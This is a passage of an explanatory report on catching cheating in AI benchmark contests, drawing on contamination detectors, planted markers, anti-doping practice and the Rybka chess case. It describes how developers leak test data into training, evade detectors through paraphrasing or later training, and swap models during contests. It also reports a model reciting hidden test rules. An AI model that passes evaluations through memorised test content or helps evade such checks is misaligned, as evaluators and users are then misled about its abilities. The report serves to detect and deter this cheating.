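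1. The tester computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order.
2. The tester shuffles the questions m times and computes the probability of each shuffled file.
3. The tester counts the shuffled files that the model rates as more probable than the published one. Call this number k.
4. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

The p-value is the chance that a model that had never seen the file would favour the published order at least this strongly. If the published order scores higher than each of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. If four of the shuffles score higher than the published order, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05.

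Getting a very small p-value would take an enormous number of shuffles, so the researchers also developed a faster version of the test. It cuts the file into about 50 pieces, compares the published order of each piece with the average of its shuffles, and tests whether the differences are positive overall.

To see what the test could catch, the researchers trained a small model on ordinary text with ten test sets mixed in. The faster version of the test detected every set that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion. It missed all three sets that appeared only once, and in practice a set had to appear about four times to be detected.

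Oren and colleagues applied the test to four public models and eight benchmarks and found little contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in 31 results about 3% of the time, and the researchers advised caution.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and found signs of contamination in all but one of the 7-billion-parameter models it tested. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) also used it, with a threshold of 0.0013. The models may well have seen those files, but the test also gives false alarms when the published order isn't random. A file that groups related questions together is easier to predict in its original order than when shuffled, even for a model that has never seen it. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least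 14 component tests of MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. Benchmark makers can prevent it by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so.

The order test also misses any copy that isn't word for word, and it is nearly useless for an olympiad. Six problems have only 720 possible orders, so the p-value can't be below 1/720 even if the model gives the original order the highest probability.

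### Planted markers

A canary string is a long random string that the makers of a test put into its files. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, has one. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any file that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. If 16 random hexadecimal digits are missing, the chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in 18 quintillion.

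A model that completes the canary string was certainly trained on text containing it, but that text may not have included the test questions, since people also quote canary strings on other web pages. Anyone who wants to train on the test can delete the string first. A model may also fail to reproduce a string that was in its training data.

Markers inside the questions are harder to remove than markers outside them. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds harmless-looking phrases, such as "Trust your intuition", to some multiple-choice questions. It assigns each phrase a random answer option and lists that option as correct in the published key, whatever the right answer is. A model that trains on the file learns to choose that option when the phrase appears.

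To check a model, the tester asks it the marked questions, finds its most common answer for each phrase, and counts how many phrases match their assigned option. If there are B phrases and K answer options, the chance that a clean model matches at least t phrases is

P = Σ C(B, i) (1/K)^i (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), summed from i = t to B,

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases from B. With eight phrases and ten options, a clean model matches at least one phrase 57% of the time, at least four 0.5% of the time, and at least seven 0.000073% of the time.

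In the experiments, five small open models matched at most one phrase before training on the marked test, and seven or eight after training on it once. The stated false-positive bound of 0.000073% is for a threshold of seven matches, the lowest count among the contaminated models. An organiser would have to fix the threshold before testing anyone.

The bound protects honest entrants, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will catch dishonest ones. A developer who suspects markers can look for the odd phrases and remove them, though this takes work. The method can't protect tests that are already public. It also depends on the model learning the planted answers, so it wouldn't catch a company that saved the questions sent to its endpoint, because the answer key isn't sent with them.

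### Odd profiles and shared mistakes

In school exams, a candidate who solves the hardest questions and fails the easy ones may have seen some answers. A common way to measure this is to count reversals, which are pairs of problems where the candidate solved the harder one but failed the easier one. An entrant that solves the first, fourth and fifth of five problems, ranked from easiest to hardest, has four reversals out of a possible six. The organiser compares this count with those of other entrants.

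This is weak evidence for models because their abilities are uneven anyway. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of problems in materials research, compared six models' scores on each problem with their scores on all the others. The median correlation was only 0.36, so a model that does well overall will often fail a problem that a weaker one solves. Difficulty ratings based on human results may be an even less reliable guide to which problems should be easy for a model.

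It is more revealing when a model knows something the question didn't supply. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working at a command line, asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Hidden tests check the range of each voice, but the instructions don't mention ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included all four ranges from the hidden tests. While solving tasks normally, the model stated possible hidden rules in 9 of 63, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

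An automatic judge made those counts, and some of the rules may be good guesses, since any harmony textbook gives vocal ranges. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker that is harder to dismiss. They edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept following the old rule.

Copied mistakes can be even stronger evidence, because two authors rarely make the same odd mistake independently. The same paper tested four base models, which have been trained on text but not yet trained to act as assistants. After Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it wrote out the next four in their published order with the official solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

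By this method, 96% of HumanEval had leaked into the ERNIE model, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions on 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6% and its rank fell from first to last. That correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those questions unaided.

Even exact matches can be misleading. Many WinoGrande sentences have a twin that differs by only a word or two, which is probably why all four models appeared to reproduce 13% to 14% of the test. HumanEval has also been public for years, so copies could have entered the training data unintentionally. If two entrants make the same strange error, one may have trained on the other's published answers.

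### Sudden jumps between versions

In a jump test, the organiser uses the scores of a company's successive models to check whether the latest gain is too large. The organiser subtracts the average earlier gain from the latest one, then divides by the standard deviation of the earlier gains to get a z-score. If past versions improved by about 5 points each, with a standard deviation of 4, a gain of 25 points has a z-score of 5.

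Gains in 2026 often didn't follow the pattern of past ones, so that number is less alarming than it would otherwise be. ARC-AGI scores rose so fast that year that a test for unusually large jumps would have flagged every leading developer for possible cheating.

A jump in score is stronger evidence of cheating when honest entrants rarely make one. Suppose 60% of cheaters show a jump of a certain size. If 1% of honest entrants also do, seeing such a jump multiplies the odds that the entrant cheated by 60, but if 20% do, it multiplies them by only three. When the field progresses quickly, more honest entrants make large jumps, so a jump is weaker evidence even if cheaters behave exactly as before. It is still a sensible way to choose which entry to re-test first.

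### How accurate the detectors are

Many other detectors test individual questions. They usually measure the probability the model assigns to a question's text, on the theory that text from its training data should get a higher probability. Researchers report a detector's accuracy as AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen question from the training data as more suspicious than a randomly chosen question that wasn't in the data. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

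Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated small models and tried ten detectors on them. In one model, contamination raised the average score by about nine points over honest training. The best detector had an AUROC of 89%, while several others performed close to chance. The best detector's AUROC fell to 80% after reinforcement learning on other questions, and to 75% when the reinforcement learning included the test questions. This later training made the contamination harder to detect but left most of its benefit, since the model still scored about seven points too high.

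Detection was even harder when the contamination came at the end of training, in models that could already reason well. Their average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but the best earlier detector reached only 59%. The models had also become more confident on similar questions that were not in their training data, which removed the difference that detectors rely on.

The table shows what these figures mean for an organiser who accepts false alarms on 1% of unseen questions. It assumes the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width.

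| AUROC | Share of contaminated questions caught |
|---|---|
| 89% | 28% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 59% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% |

Combining many questions makes contamination easier to detect. With an AUROC of 70% on single questions, the average difference between 30 contaminated questions and 30 clean ones would typically have a z-score of nearly 3. But the organiser then needs clean questions of the same kind, and could use those to test the model's ability directly.

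Contamination can also come from reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that five existing detectors averaged between 42% and 59% on this kind of contamination. They proposed a new detector that prompts the model for a solution, then for a different solution to the same problem, and compares how uncertain the model was at each step of the two answers. If the pattern barely changes, the model may have learned one fixed route to the answer. The new detector averaged 70% on one model and 64% on another.

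Wang and colleagues found no clear gain in scores from brief reinforcement learning on test questions, so the contamination that is hardest to detect may also do less harm, though longer training could change that. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and outsiders can't deliberately contaminate a commercial model to test a detector on it.

Paraphrasing makes detection harder because most methods look for familiar wording. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewritten solutions evaded detectors. In their own experiments, the models trained on worked solutions that the detectors had no access to. Software can search for rephrased questions, but one such tool needs the training data itself (*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*), and few companies share that data.

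Many endpoints also hide some or all of the model's probabilities, which rules out the order test and most of these detectors. Tao and colleagues needed only the three most likely tokens at each step, with almost no loss of accuracy, but some endpoints don't provide even those. Fresh problems and planted markers still work because they require only the model's replies.

Another test that needs only a model's replies hides one of a question's answer options and asks the model to fill it in. Wohnig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 supplied the hidden option on MMLU 57% of the time. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed far fewer options correctly on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks, but they still got some right. A model can sometimes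 infer the hidden option without having seen the question, for example 80 when the visible options are 10, 20 and 40.

### What an organiser can do with a positive result

An organiser who tries many tests will get false alarms. If the organiser runs five independent tests on each of ten honest entrants, and each test has a 1% false positive rate, the chance of flagging at least one entrant is about 40%. The organiser should therefore choose the tests and thresholds before the contest, and correct for the number of tests.

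When a statistical test suggests cheating, the organiser should usually run the frozen entry again on supervised computers, with enough new problems to measure a drop in performance. If the entry does as well as before, its score can stand. If it does much worse, the organiser has grounds to withhold the score and audit the entrant's logs and training data. Unlike a contamination detector, the re-test measures the ability that the contest was meant to measure.

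Wohnig and colleagues would disqualify an entrant for proven leakage. A drop in score on new problems doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a positive result from a detector with an AUROC of 70%. A model that reproduces sealed problems word for word, with their official answers, comes much closer. Even then, the organiser would have to find out how the problems leaked before accusing the entrant of stealing them, since the leak could have come from the organiser's own staff.

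## What drug testing in sport catches and misses

A drug leaves traces in the body, so anti-doping officials have physical evidence that chess arbiters and the organisers of AI contests lack. They can also test athletes at home without warning. Even so, they seem to catch only a small share of the athletes who dope.

### How officials test an athlete

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules, known as the World Anti-Doping Code, and accredits the laboratories that analyse samples. National agencies and sports federations carry out most of the tests, some through the International Testing Agency (ITA). A new version of the Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries have not finished preparing for it.

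Anti-doping agencies test some athletes at random and others because of their sport, their recent results or a tip. France's agency, AFLD, received 264 reports of possible doping in 2025 and sent testers on 47 missions as a result, according to its *Activity Report* (2026). Those missions led to six positive tests and five other violations, such as refusing a test. Across the agency's whole programme, 0.82% of samples were positive. A mission can involve several samples, but even at five per mission, the positive rate for these missions would be about three times the programme's average.

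An athlete can take steroids during training, stop in time to pass a test on race day, and keep the muscle. Testers therefore visit athletes between competitions. World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, reports that 4,073 of the 5,345 samples in its 2025 programme were collected outside competitions.

Athletes in the highest-risk groups must name an hour every day when drug testers can find them (Davoren and colleagues, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, 2024). Three failures in 12 months, such as missed tests, can lead to a ban. The Canadian swimmer Penny Oleksiak, for example, accepted a two-year suspension in November 2025 (Athletics Illustrated, *India is the most doped country for third consecutive year*). The rule allows for honest mistakes, but it also lets an athlete who fears a test miss two in a year without a ban.

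An officer watches the athlete provide urine. The athlete divides it between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. The laboratory receives a code number instead of a name, and analyses the A sample first. If it is positive, the athlete can ask for an analysis of the B sample, and the finding stands only if the two agree. Testing takes up about half of a national agency's budget, according to *Exploring the perceptions of athletes and DCOs on the remote sampling procedure*.

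### How many athletes dope

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*, and about 298,000 in 2024, the latest year in WADA's annual figures, a rise of 3.2%. Roughly 2,300 of the 2024 samples were positive, or 0.78%, compared with 0.80% in 2023 and 0.77% in 2022. Some athletes who test positive have medical permission to use the drug, which is why AFLD closed 16 of its cases in 2025.

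The rate of positive tests depends on the quality of the testing as well as the amount of doping. In 2024 it was 3.6% in India and 0.2% in China, according to National Herald's *India tops global doping violations list in WADA 2024 testing report*. By mid-December 2025, India had found 110 positives in 7,068 tests that year, a rate of 1.6%, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025). Positives also fell in weightlifting, where the sport's federation counted 28 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and seven in 2025 (IWF, 2026). These falls could mean that fewer athletes doped or that more of them learned how to pass the tests.

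Researchers therefore estimate prevalence in other ways. De Hon, Kuipers and van Bottenburg reviewed the evidence in 2015 and concluded that 14% to 39% of adult elite athletes doped deliberately. The lower figure matches an estimate by Sottas and colleagues (2011), who looked for signs of blood doping in 7,289 samples from 2,737 track and field athletes.

Two surveys from 2011 produced even higher figures. Ulrich and colleagues (2018) questioned athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the first event and 57.1% at the second had knowingly doped in the past year. They used randomised response, a technique that hides which question each person is answering. A typical version works like this:

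1. The athlete thinks of a relative's birthday and keeps it secret.
2. If it falls between the 1st and the 10th of the month, the athlete answers a harmless question: is the birthday in the first half of the year?
3. If it falls later in the month, the athlete answers the real question: have you knowingly doped in the past 12 months?
4. The researchers see only a yes or a no.

Suppose 1,200 athletes take part and 550 say yes. About 400 of them got the harmless question, and about 200 of those should have said yes. The other 350 yeses came from the 800 who got the doping question, so about 44% of athletes doped. In general, if a share p of people get the doping question, half of the others say yes, and λ is the overall share of yeses, the estimated prevalence is

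(λ − (1 − p)/2) / p.

The calculation works only if people follow the instructions. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used methods of this kind. Fewer than half measured how many people ignored the instructions, and in those studies the average was 28.8%. Confused or hurried people may answer at random, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 14% of athletes dope and 29% answer at random, the estimate will be about 24%.

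Random answers alone are unlikely to explain the 2011 results. About 82% of athletes would have had to answer randomly to turn a true rate of 14% into 43.6%. No amount of evenly random answering could produce 57.1%, though a habit of tapping "yes" could. Ulrich and colleagues tried many assumptions about respondents who didn't follow the instructions and concluded that they had probably not overestimated doping. One reason they gave was that athletes who lied to protect themselves would have lowered the figure.

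A second survey at the same events, reported in *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022), gave much lower estimates. It used the single sample count, which mixes the doping question with several harmless ones and asks athletes only for their total number of yeses. With four harmless questions that each have a 50% chance of a yes, the average total should be 2.0 if nobody has doped, so an average of 2.2 would suggest that 20% of athletes had. The table compares both surveys with the drug test results from the two events, which come from *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review.

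| Measure | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Randomised response | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Single sample count | 21.2% | 10.6% |

The surveys don't even agree on which event had more doping. The lower figures are somewhat doubtful because the single sample count also implied that only 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games took nutritional supplements. The other method gave 70.1%, which is easier to believe of elite athletes. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues re-analysed both sets of answers in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (2023) and criticised the single sample count. But Sagoe and colleagues point out that researchers often lack firm evidence for choosing one set of assumptions over another.

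Newer estimates are lower than the 2018 ones. Sagoe and colleagues pooled studies of competitive athletes at all levels, not just the elite, and estimated that 14.1% had doped in the past year in studies that covered several sports (margin of error 8.9% to 21.1%) and 12.7% in studies of a single sport. Davoren and colleagues asked 1,398 American athletes directly and estimated 6.5% to 9.2%, which is probably too low because some people won't admit to doping even anonymously. The evidence is too weak for a precise figure, but all these estimates are many times the rate of positive tests.

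### Why a negative test proves little

If 14% to 39% of athletes dope and 0.78% of samples are positive, one test catches about 2% to 6% of dopers. This is a rough estimate because testers don't choose athletes at random and some positives are accidental.

Suppose the chance is 3%. If every test is independent, the chance of catching a doper at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ.

Ten tests catch 26% of dopers, but most athletes take far fewer. *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport* uses American records of 13,646 athletes, and those never sanctioned gave a median of two samples. Two tests would catch 6% of dopers. Some leading swimmers were tested 16 to 35 times in 2024, according to Shine's *World Aquatics releases anti-doping data from 2024*. A doper tested that often would have a 39% to 66% chance of failing at least once.

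Even these figures are too optimistic, because the tests are not independent. Suppose nine dopers in ten time their doses so well that they never fail, while the tenth has a 30% chance of failing each test. A single test catches 3% of all dopers, as before. But ten tests catch just under 10%, instead of the 26% they would catch if they were independent, and more testing can't raise that above 10%.

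Athletes can time their doses to avoid detection because many drugs leave the body long before their benefits fade. EPO, for example, is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Ashenden and colleagues reported in 2006 that small doses could become undetectable in urine within 12 to 18 hours, whereas the extra red cells last for weeks. An athlete who injects in the evening may need to avoid testers only until the following afternoon. Once the drug has cleared, testing again the next day adds almost nothing.

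Any warning of a test makes it easier to evade. An athlete who knows a day ahead can delay a dose. At India's University Games in December 2025, only one athlete reportedly turned up for some events because the others had fled the testers.

### Comparing athletes with themselves

WADA launched the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009, according to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*. The passport tests for the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. The blood version tracks values such as haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the proportion of young red cells. The drug EPO raises both. After the athlete stops taking it, haemoglobin stays high for a while but young red cells become unusually scarce.

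The program starts with the normal range for people in general and narrows it as each athlete's results come in. Suppose haemoglobin averages 150 grams per litre across athletes, individual averages have a standard deviation of 10, and each person's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. The first reading should fall between 121 and 179 for 99% of honest athletes. After five readings that average 145, the range for the sixth is 131 to 159. A reading of 165 would then stand out, although it would be normal for many other people.

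Training, dehydration and high altitude also change the blood, so experts review an unusual profile before an agency brings a case. The method also needs several samples from each athlete, but in the American records only 3,905 of the 13,646 athletes had more than three. If an athlete was already doping when first sampled, the passport will record doped values as normal.

The athlete biological passport has probably deterred some doping. After it arrived in professional cycling, extreme proportions of young red cells became much rarer in riders' samples. Iljukov and colleagues (2020) found that elite Russian women's times in distance races got slower after the passport was introduced. But other anti-doping measures changed in the same years, and cyclists may have switched to smaller doses instead of stopping.

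Smaller doses of EPO can give athletes a useful benefit without pushing their blood values outside their personal range. In a 2011 experiment, Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers EPO injections twice a week for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, roughly the gain from two bags of transfused blood. The passport software did not flag any of them while they were taking the drug. The experiment was small, and the passport program has since added new markers.

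### Testing old samples again

Testers can also freeze a sample and retest it when methods improve. The 2008 and 2012 Olympics show how much this can reveal. As of 2013, officials had counted 14 positives among 4,770 samples from Beijing and 11 among 5,062 from London, according to *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee’s anti-doping policies*.

Laboratories then learned to detect breakdown products of steroids that stay in the body for much longer than the drugs themselves. By July 2016, the International Olympic Committee had re-tested 1,243 of the stored samples and found 98 more positives:

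| Games | Samples re-tested | New positives |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 840 | 60 |
| London 2012 | 403 | 38 |

That is a positive rate of nearly 8%, but it is a poor guide to prevalence because the committee had concentrated on athletes it considered important to check, such as medallists and those likely to compete in 2016. Re-testing of the London samples continued for years. The ITA eventually reported 73 violations from the re-tests, and athletes lost 31 medals.

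Storage has since become routine at the Olympics. The ITA will keep all 6,130 samples from the 2024 Paris Games for up to ten years, according to The Star's *Four per cent increase* (2024). Storage is less common elsewhere. Sport Ireland collected 2,029 samples in 2024 and put only 108 samples into long-term storage that year.

Re-testing stored samples can catch athletes who correctly judged that laboratories could not detect their doping at the time. But the honest athletes who finished behind them got their medals years late, without the ceremony and often without the sponsorship that would have followed.

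### What AI organisers can borrow

An entrant that knows when a contest is could put a stronger model behind its endpoint for that week and remove it afterwards. Unannounced tests make this riskier. The entry rules could let the organiser give any frozen entry new problems at a few hours' notice for two months after the contest. The organiser could choose some entries by lot, so that being chosen would not imply suspicion.

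Surprise tests are less useful for catching contamination than for catching doping. Drugs leave the body, but leaked answers stay in a frozen model's weights, so the organiser can look for them at any time. A more serious problem is that a company, unlike an athlete, can present one system for inspection and enter another in the contest. A surprise test is therefore of little use unless the organiser holds the entry or can verify which weights are running.

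Individual baselines don't carry over from one model to the next, but they could help with a single model on public sale. An organiser could send the model new questions from the same generator every week, work out its normal range of scores, and check whether its score in contest week falls inside that range. A rise that disappeared the following week would suggest that the entrant had temporarily swapped in a different model.

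But companies often update their products, and each update would require a new baseline. An unreleased model would have no baseline. A baseline would also miss help on a single problem, much as the passport misses small doses.

**Stored evidence** may be the most useful of the four methods. An organiser could keep the frozen entry, its logs and its answers, then retest them as detection improves. It can copy the files and test them as often as it likes, whereas repeated testing uses up a urine sample. If a company won't hand over its weights, it could leave an encrypted copy with a trusted third party and publish the hash.

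The main weakness of re-testing is that many AI entrants write their own logs, and storing a false log doesn't make it reliable. A company could also delete the weights, so the rules should treat deletion like evading a tester, which is one of the 11 kinds of violation listed in *Gender Differences in Anti-Doping Rule Violations Based on a 19-Year Data Analysis*. The organiser must also keep software and hardware that can run the old model. The first re-test should come within weeks, not after eight years as with the Beijing samples, because a company may raise money on a result within months. Later re-tests should follow as new methods appear.

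**Anonymous surveys of staff** could help show how common cheating is, which none of the other methods does. As in chess, the rate of cheating affects how likely a flagged entrant is to be innocent. An independent researcher could use randomised response to ask engineers across the industry whether they had knowingly broken a contest's rules in the past year. *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* cites a meta-analysis which found that such methods give more valid answers to sensitive questions than direct questioning does.

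The survey would need many respondents, because the technique protects them by adding noise. If 14% of staff had broken the rules, a birthday-method survey of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. With 40 people, the margin would be about 20 points, so surveying a single small laboratory would reveal almost nothing.

Even a precise survey result would be hard to interpret. Athletes are usually responsible for what is in their own bodies, but one engineer can contaminate an entry that a hundred colleagues worked on in good faith. If 2% of staff admit to cheating, they might all work for one company or be spread across twenty. Asking whether people know of any cheating would reach more witnesses, but several might report the same case. Staff who own shares in their company also have a reason to keep quiet, and they may not trust a survey that reaches them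 through their employer.

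## Investigations, penalties and appeals

Catching a cheat deters others only if something costly follows. Suppose a company gains G by cheating unnoticed and loses L if the organiser catches it, both compared with competing honestly. If p is the chance that the organiser catches it, cheating pays on average when

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G/(G + L).

Suppose an entrant would gain $50 million by cheating undetected. If being caught would cost it $10 million, the organiser has to catch more than 83% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable. If being caught would cost it $200 million, catching just over 20% is enough. An organiser who can't inspect entrants' computers is very unlikely to catch 83% of cheats, so the size of the loss matters a great deal.

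The formula assumes that a company caught cheating loses its gain. But a start-up that raised money on a false result may keep the money if the cheating is discovered a year later. In that case, cheating pays when p is below G/L. With a loss of $200 million, the threshold rises to 25%, and with a loss of $10 million, cheating pays even if the organiser catches every cheat.

Mistaken convictions also weaken deterrence, because entrants risk the penalty even if they don't cheat. If an honest entrant has a chance f of suffering the same penalty, the threshold becomes (G + fL)/(G + L). With a 5% chance and a loss of $200 million, the threshold rises from 20% to 24%.

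The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. An executive whose bonus depends on the result may profit from cheating even if the company doesn't, and may have left before anyone finds out. And a company can't pay more than it owns, which for a young start-up may be far less than $200 million.

### Why companies may cheat in self-defence

A company that would rather compete honestly may cheat if it expects its rivals to. Suppose two equally able companies compete for a contract worth $50 million. Cheating against an honest rival raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and costs an average of $5 million in effort and penalties. The table shows what the company can expect to earn.

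| | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Company is honest | $25 million | $10 million |
| Company cheats | $35 million | $20 million |

The company and its rival each earn $10 million more by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and earn $20 million each, when they could have earned $25 million each by staying honest. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) cite several papers that model doping this way.

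Rivals are rarely equal, though. In *The Economics of Doping*, Berentsen (2002) studied two players with unequal chances of winning who secretly and simultaneously decide whether to take drugs. When both choose at random in equilibrium, the favourite is more likely to dope than the underdog. In some cases, the favourite wins less often than if doping were impossible.

In a simplified example, the leading company wins 80% of the time if both companies are honest or both cheat, 90% if only the leader cheats, and 50% if only the underdog cheats. With $50 million at stake, cheating is worth $5 million to the leader against an honest underdog and $15 million against a cheating one. If cheating costs $9 million, the leader wants to cheat only when it expects the underdog to. In equilibrium, the leader cheats 60% of the time and the underdog 40%, and the leader's chance of winning falls slightly,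 to 78.8%. A leader in this position would benefit from checks that bind both companies, so the strongest entrants may support them.

Random audits can't eliminate cheating if the organiser decides each time whether an audit is worth the money. If nobody cheated, the organiser would stop paying for audits because they would find nothing, and cheating would become worthwhile again. Buechel and colleagues explain that such inspection games have no equilibrium in which each side always does the same thing, so the models predict an intermediate level of doping in sport.

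Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and always works, and catching a cheat is worth $1 million to the organiser. Audits then pay for themselves only if at least 10% of entrants cheat, so the cheating rate settles at 10%. A larger penalty doesn't change that rate. It only reduces the auditing needed, from 83% of entries when a caught cheat loses $10 million to 20% when the loss is $200 million. If sponsors would leave after a scandal, so that catching a cheat is worth only $500,000, the cheating rate rises to 20%.

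An organiser can avoid this problem by committing to an audit rate before entries close and setting the money aside, so that it can't save money by skipping audits. In the example, auditing 25% of entries would then deter everyone if the loss is $200 million, but the organiser would have to keep paying for audits that find nothing.

An organiser can also concentrate enforcement on the winners. *The economics of doping* concludes that penalties based on an athlete's ranking need fewer tests to stop doping than the Olympic rules of the time did. In a later model by the economist O'Sullivan, penalties proportional to the prizes can always produce an equilibrium in which nobody dopes, even if tests can miss doping. For a company, the relevant prize is mostly the commercial value of winning, which an organiser can only estimate.

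### The Rybka case

The closest precedent is the case of Rybka, a commercial chess program by Vasik Rajlich that won the World Computer Chess Championship every year from 2007 to 2010. The organiser, the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), required every program to be its developers' original work and entrants to name anyone else whose code they had used. In June 2011 the ICGA ruled that Rajlich had copied from two other programs without saying so. It took away the four titles, demanded the prize money back and banned him for life.

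*Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, gives the ICGA's side. One co-author, David Levy, was the ICGA's president during the case.

Suspicion arose after Rajlich said in 2007 that a new program, Strelka, was a clone of Rybka. Strelka's author said he had based it on Fruit, a program by Fabien Letouzey that had come second in the 2005 championship and whose code was public. If both men were right, Rybka had a lot in common with Fruit. Letouzey had left computer chess and learned of the connection only in January 2011. In March he and 13 other programmers asked the ICGA to investigate.

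The ICGA set up a 34-member panel. It had no access to Rybka's source code, so its investigators reverse-engineered the executable files. They concentrated on the evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. Rybka and Fruit used the same formulas for the value of most pieces on each square, and the same methods for counting a piece's available moves and assessing the king's safety. The panel reported that Rybka's evaluation was 7.5 standard deviations from those of other programs but nearly identical to Fruit's.

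Early versions of Rybka also contained hundreds of lines that appeared to come from Crafty, another program with public code. Some of these lines were obsolete and served no purpose, which makes independent invention very unlikely. But these versions predate the commercial release, so the lines are better evidence of how Rajlich had worked than of what was in the programs that won the titles. The panel also pointed to Rybka's rating, which had risen from about 2064 to 2919 in little over a year, when a gain of 50 to 100 points was normal. This evidence is weaker, since an honest breakthrough could have the same effect.

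Sixteen members voted that Rajlich was guilty and none voted that he was innocent. The other 18 didn't vote.

Rajlich had said years earlier that he went through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards and took many things". According to van den Herik and colleagues, Levy asked him for a defence at least six times between February and June 2011, and he never gave one. *FIDE Rules on ICGA* does include a forum post by Schroder containing a reply in which Rajlich called one document "horribly bogus" and said the "Rybka code" in it was someone's imagination. This objection has some force, because anyone who reconstructs readable code from a finished program has to choose names and a layout, and can make it look more like Fruit than the original did. Rajlich could have answered the question by showing his own source code to an independent expert.

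Rajlich's best-known defender was Søren Riis, a computer scientist and moderator of Rybka's forum. In ChessBase's *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)*, Riis writes that he too found the panel's side-by-side code tables "highly incriminating" at first, but came to think them misleading. He also complained that many of the accusers were Rybka's competitors, though ChessBase, which published his defense, had sold Rybka 3. Watkins (2013), a mathematician who had helped with the comparison, replied that the panel had considered whether Rajlich took only ideas from Fruit and had found that he took more.

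Van den Herik and colleagues answer the complaint about competitors by asking whether athletics officials should ignore a doping report because it comes from a rival. They shouldn't, and rivals are often the best witnesses. But in this case rivals also helped run the inquiry. Robert Hyatt, one of the three people in charge of the panel, had written Crafty, and another of the three belonged to the team behind HIARCS, a competing program.

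The inquiry also examined only versions up to 2.3.2a and spent most of its effort on one from December 2005. Rybka 3 came out in August 2008, before the last three of the four titles, so the case against those three depended on the inference that later versions had inherited the copied parts. Levy's legal argument made this less of a problem by basing the offence on the entry forms. According to SonofPearl's *Rybka Ban Reaffirmed by ICGA*, Levy held that Rajlich had failed in his duty on the forms every year from 2006 to 2010. Proving that someone left a name off a form is easier than deciding how much borrowing is too much. Critics still objected to the procedure. According to rebel13.nl, a site that collects their objections, the rules of the time let the tournament director inspect code during a championship but did not cover undoing results afterwards, and the ICGA refused an appeal.

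Rajlich and a supporter, Chris Whittington, then complained to FIDE's ethics commission. They received its ruling in 2015, almost four years after the ban. Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015) quotes the main finding, that the ICGA had broken FIDE's code by banning Rajlich for life without a clear basis in its statutes or "sufficient procedural guarantees". FIDE gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes.

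The ruling didn't restore Rajlich's titles. Posts in a forum thread, *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, quote FIDE as saying that it had no power to hear an appeal against the disqualification. They also quote a finding that there was no evidence of partiality in the ICGA's executive committee. The ICGA's charter allowed bans of any length, but one poster points out that it dated only from 2011, after all five championships.

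The ban also had less effect than its wording suggested. The Dutch computer chess association refused to apply it, and Rybka won the association's tournament in 2012. ChessBase later hired Rajlich to write new versions of its leading program, Fritz.

### What the organiser should have to prove

Anti-doping law treats disqualification separately from blame. Under the World Anti-Doping Code's strict liability rule, a banned substance in an athlete's sample is a violation, and the agency doesn't have to show that the athlete meant to take it. An athlete in an individual sport loses the result even if someone else spiked their drink, but can shorten or avoid a ban by showing how the drug got there and who was at fault.

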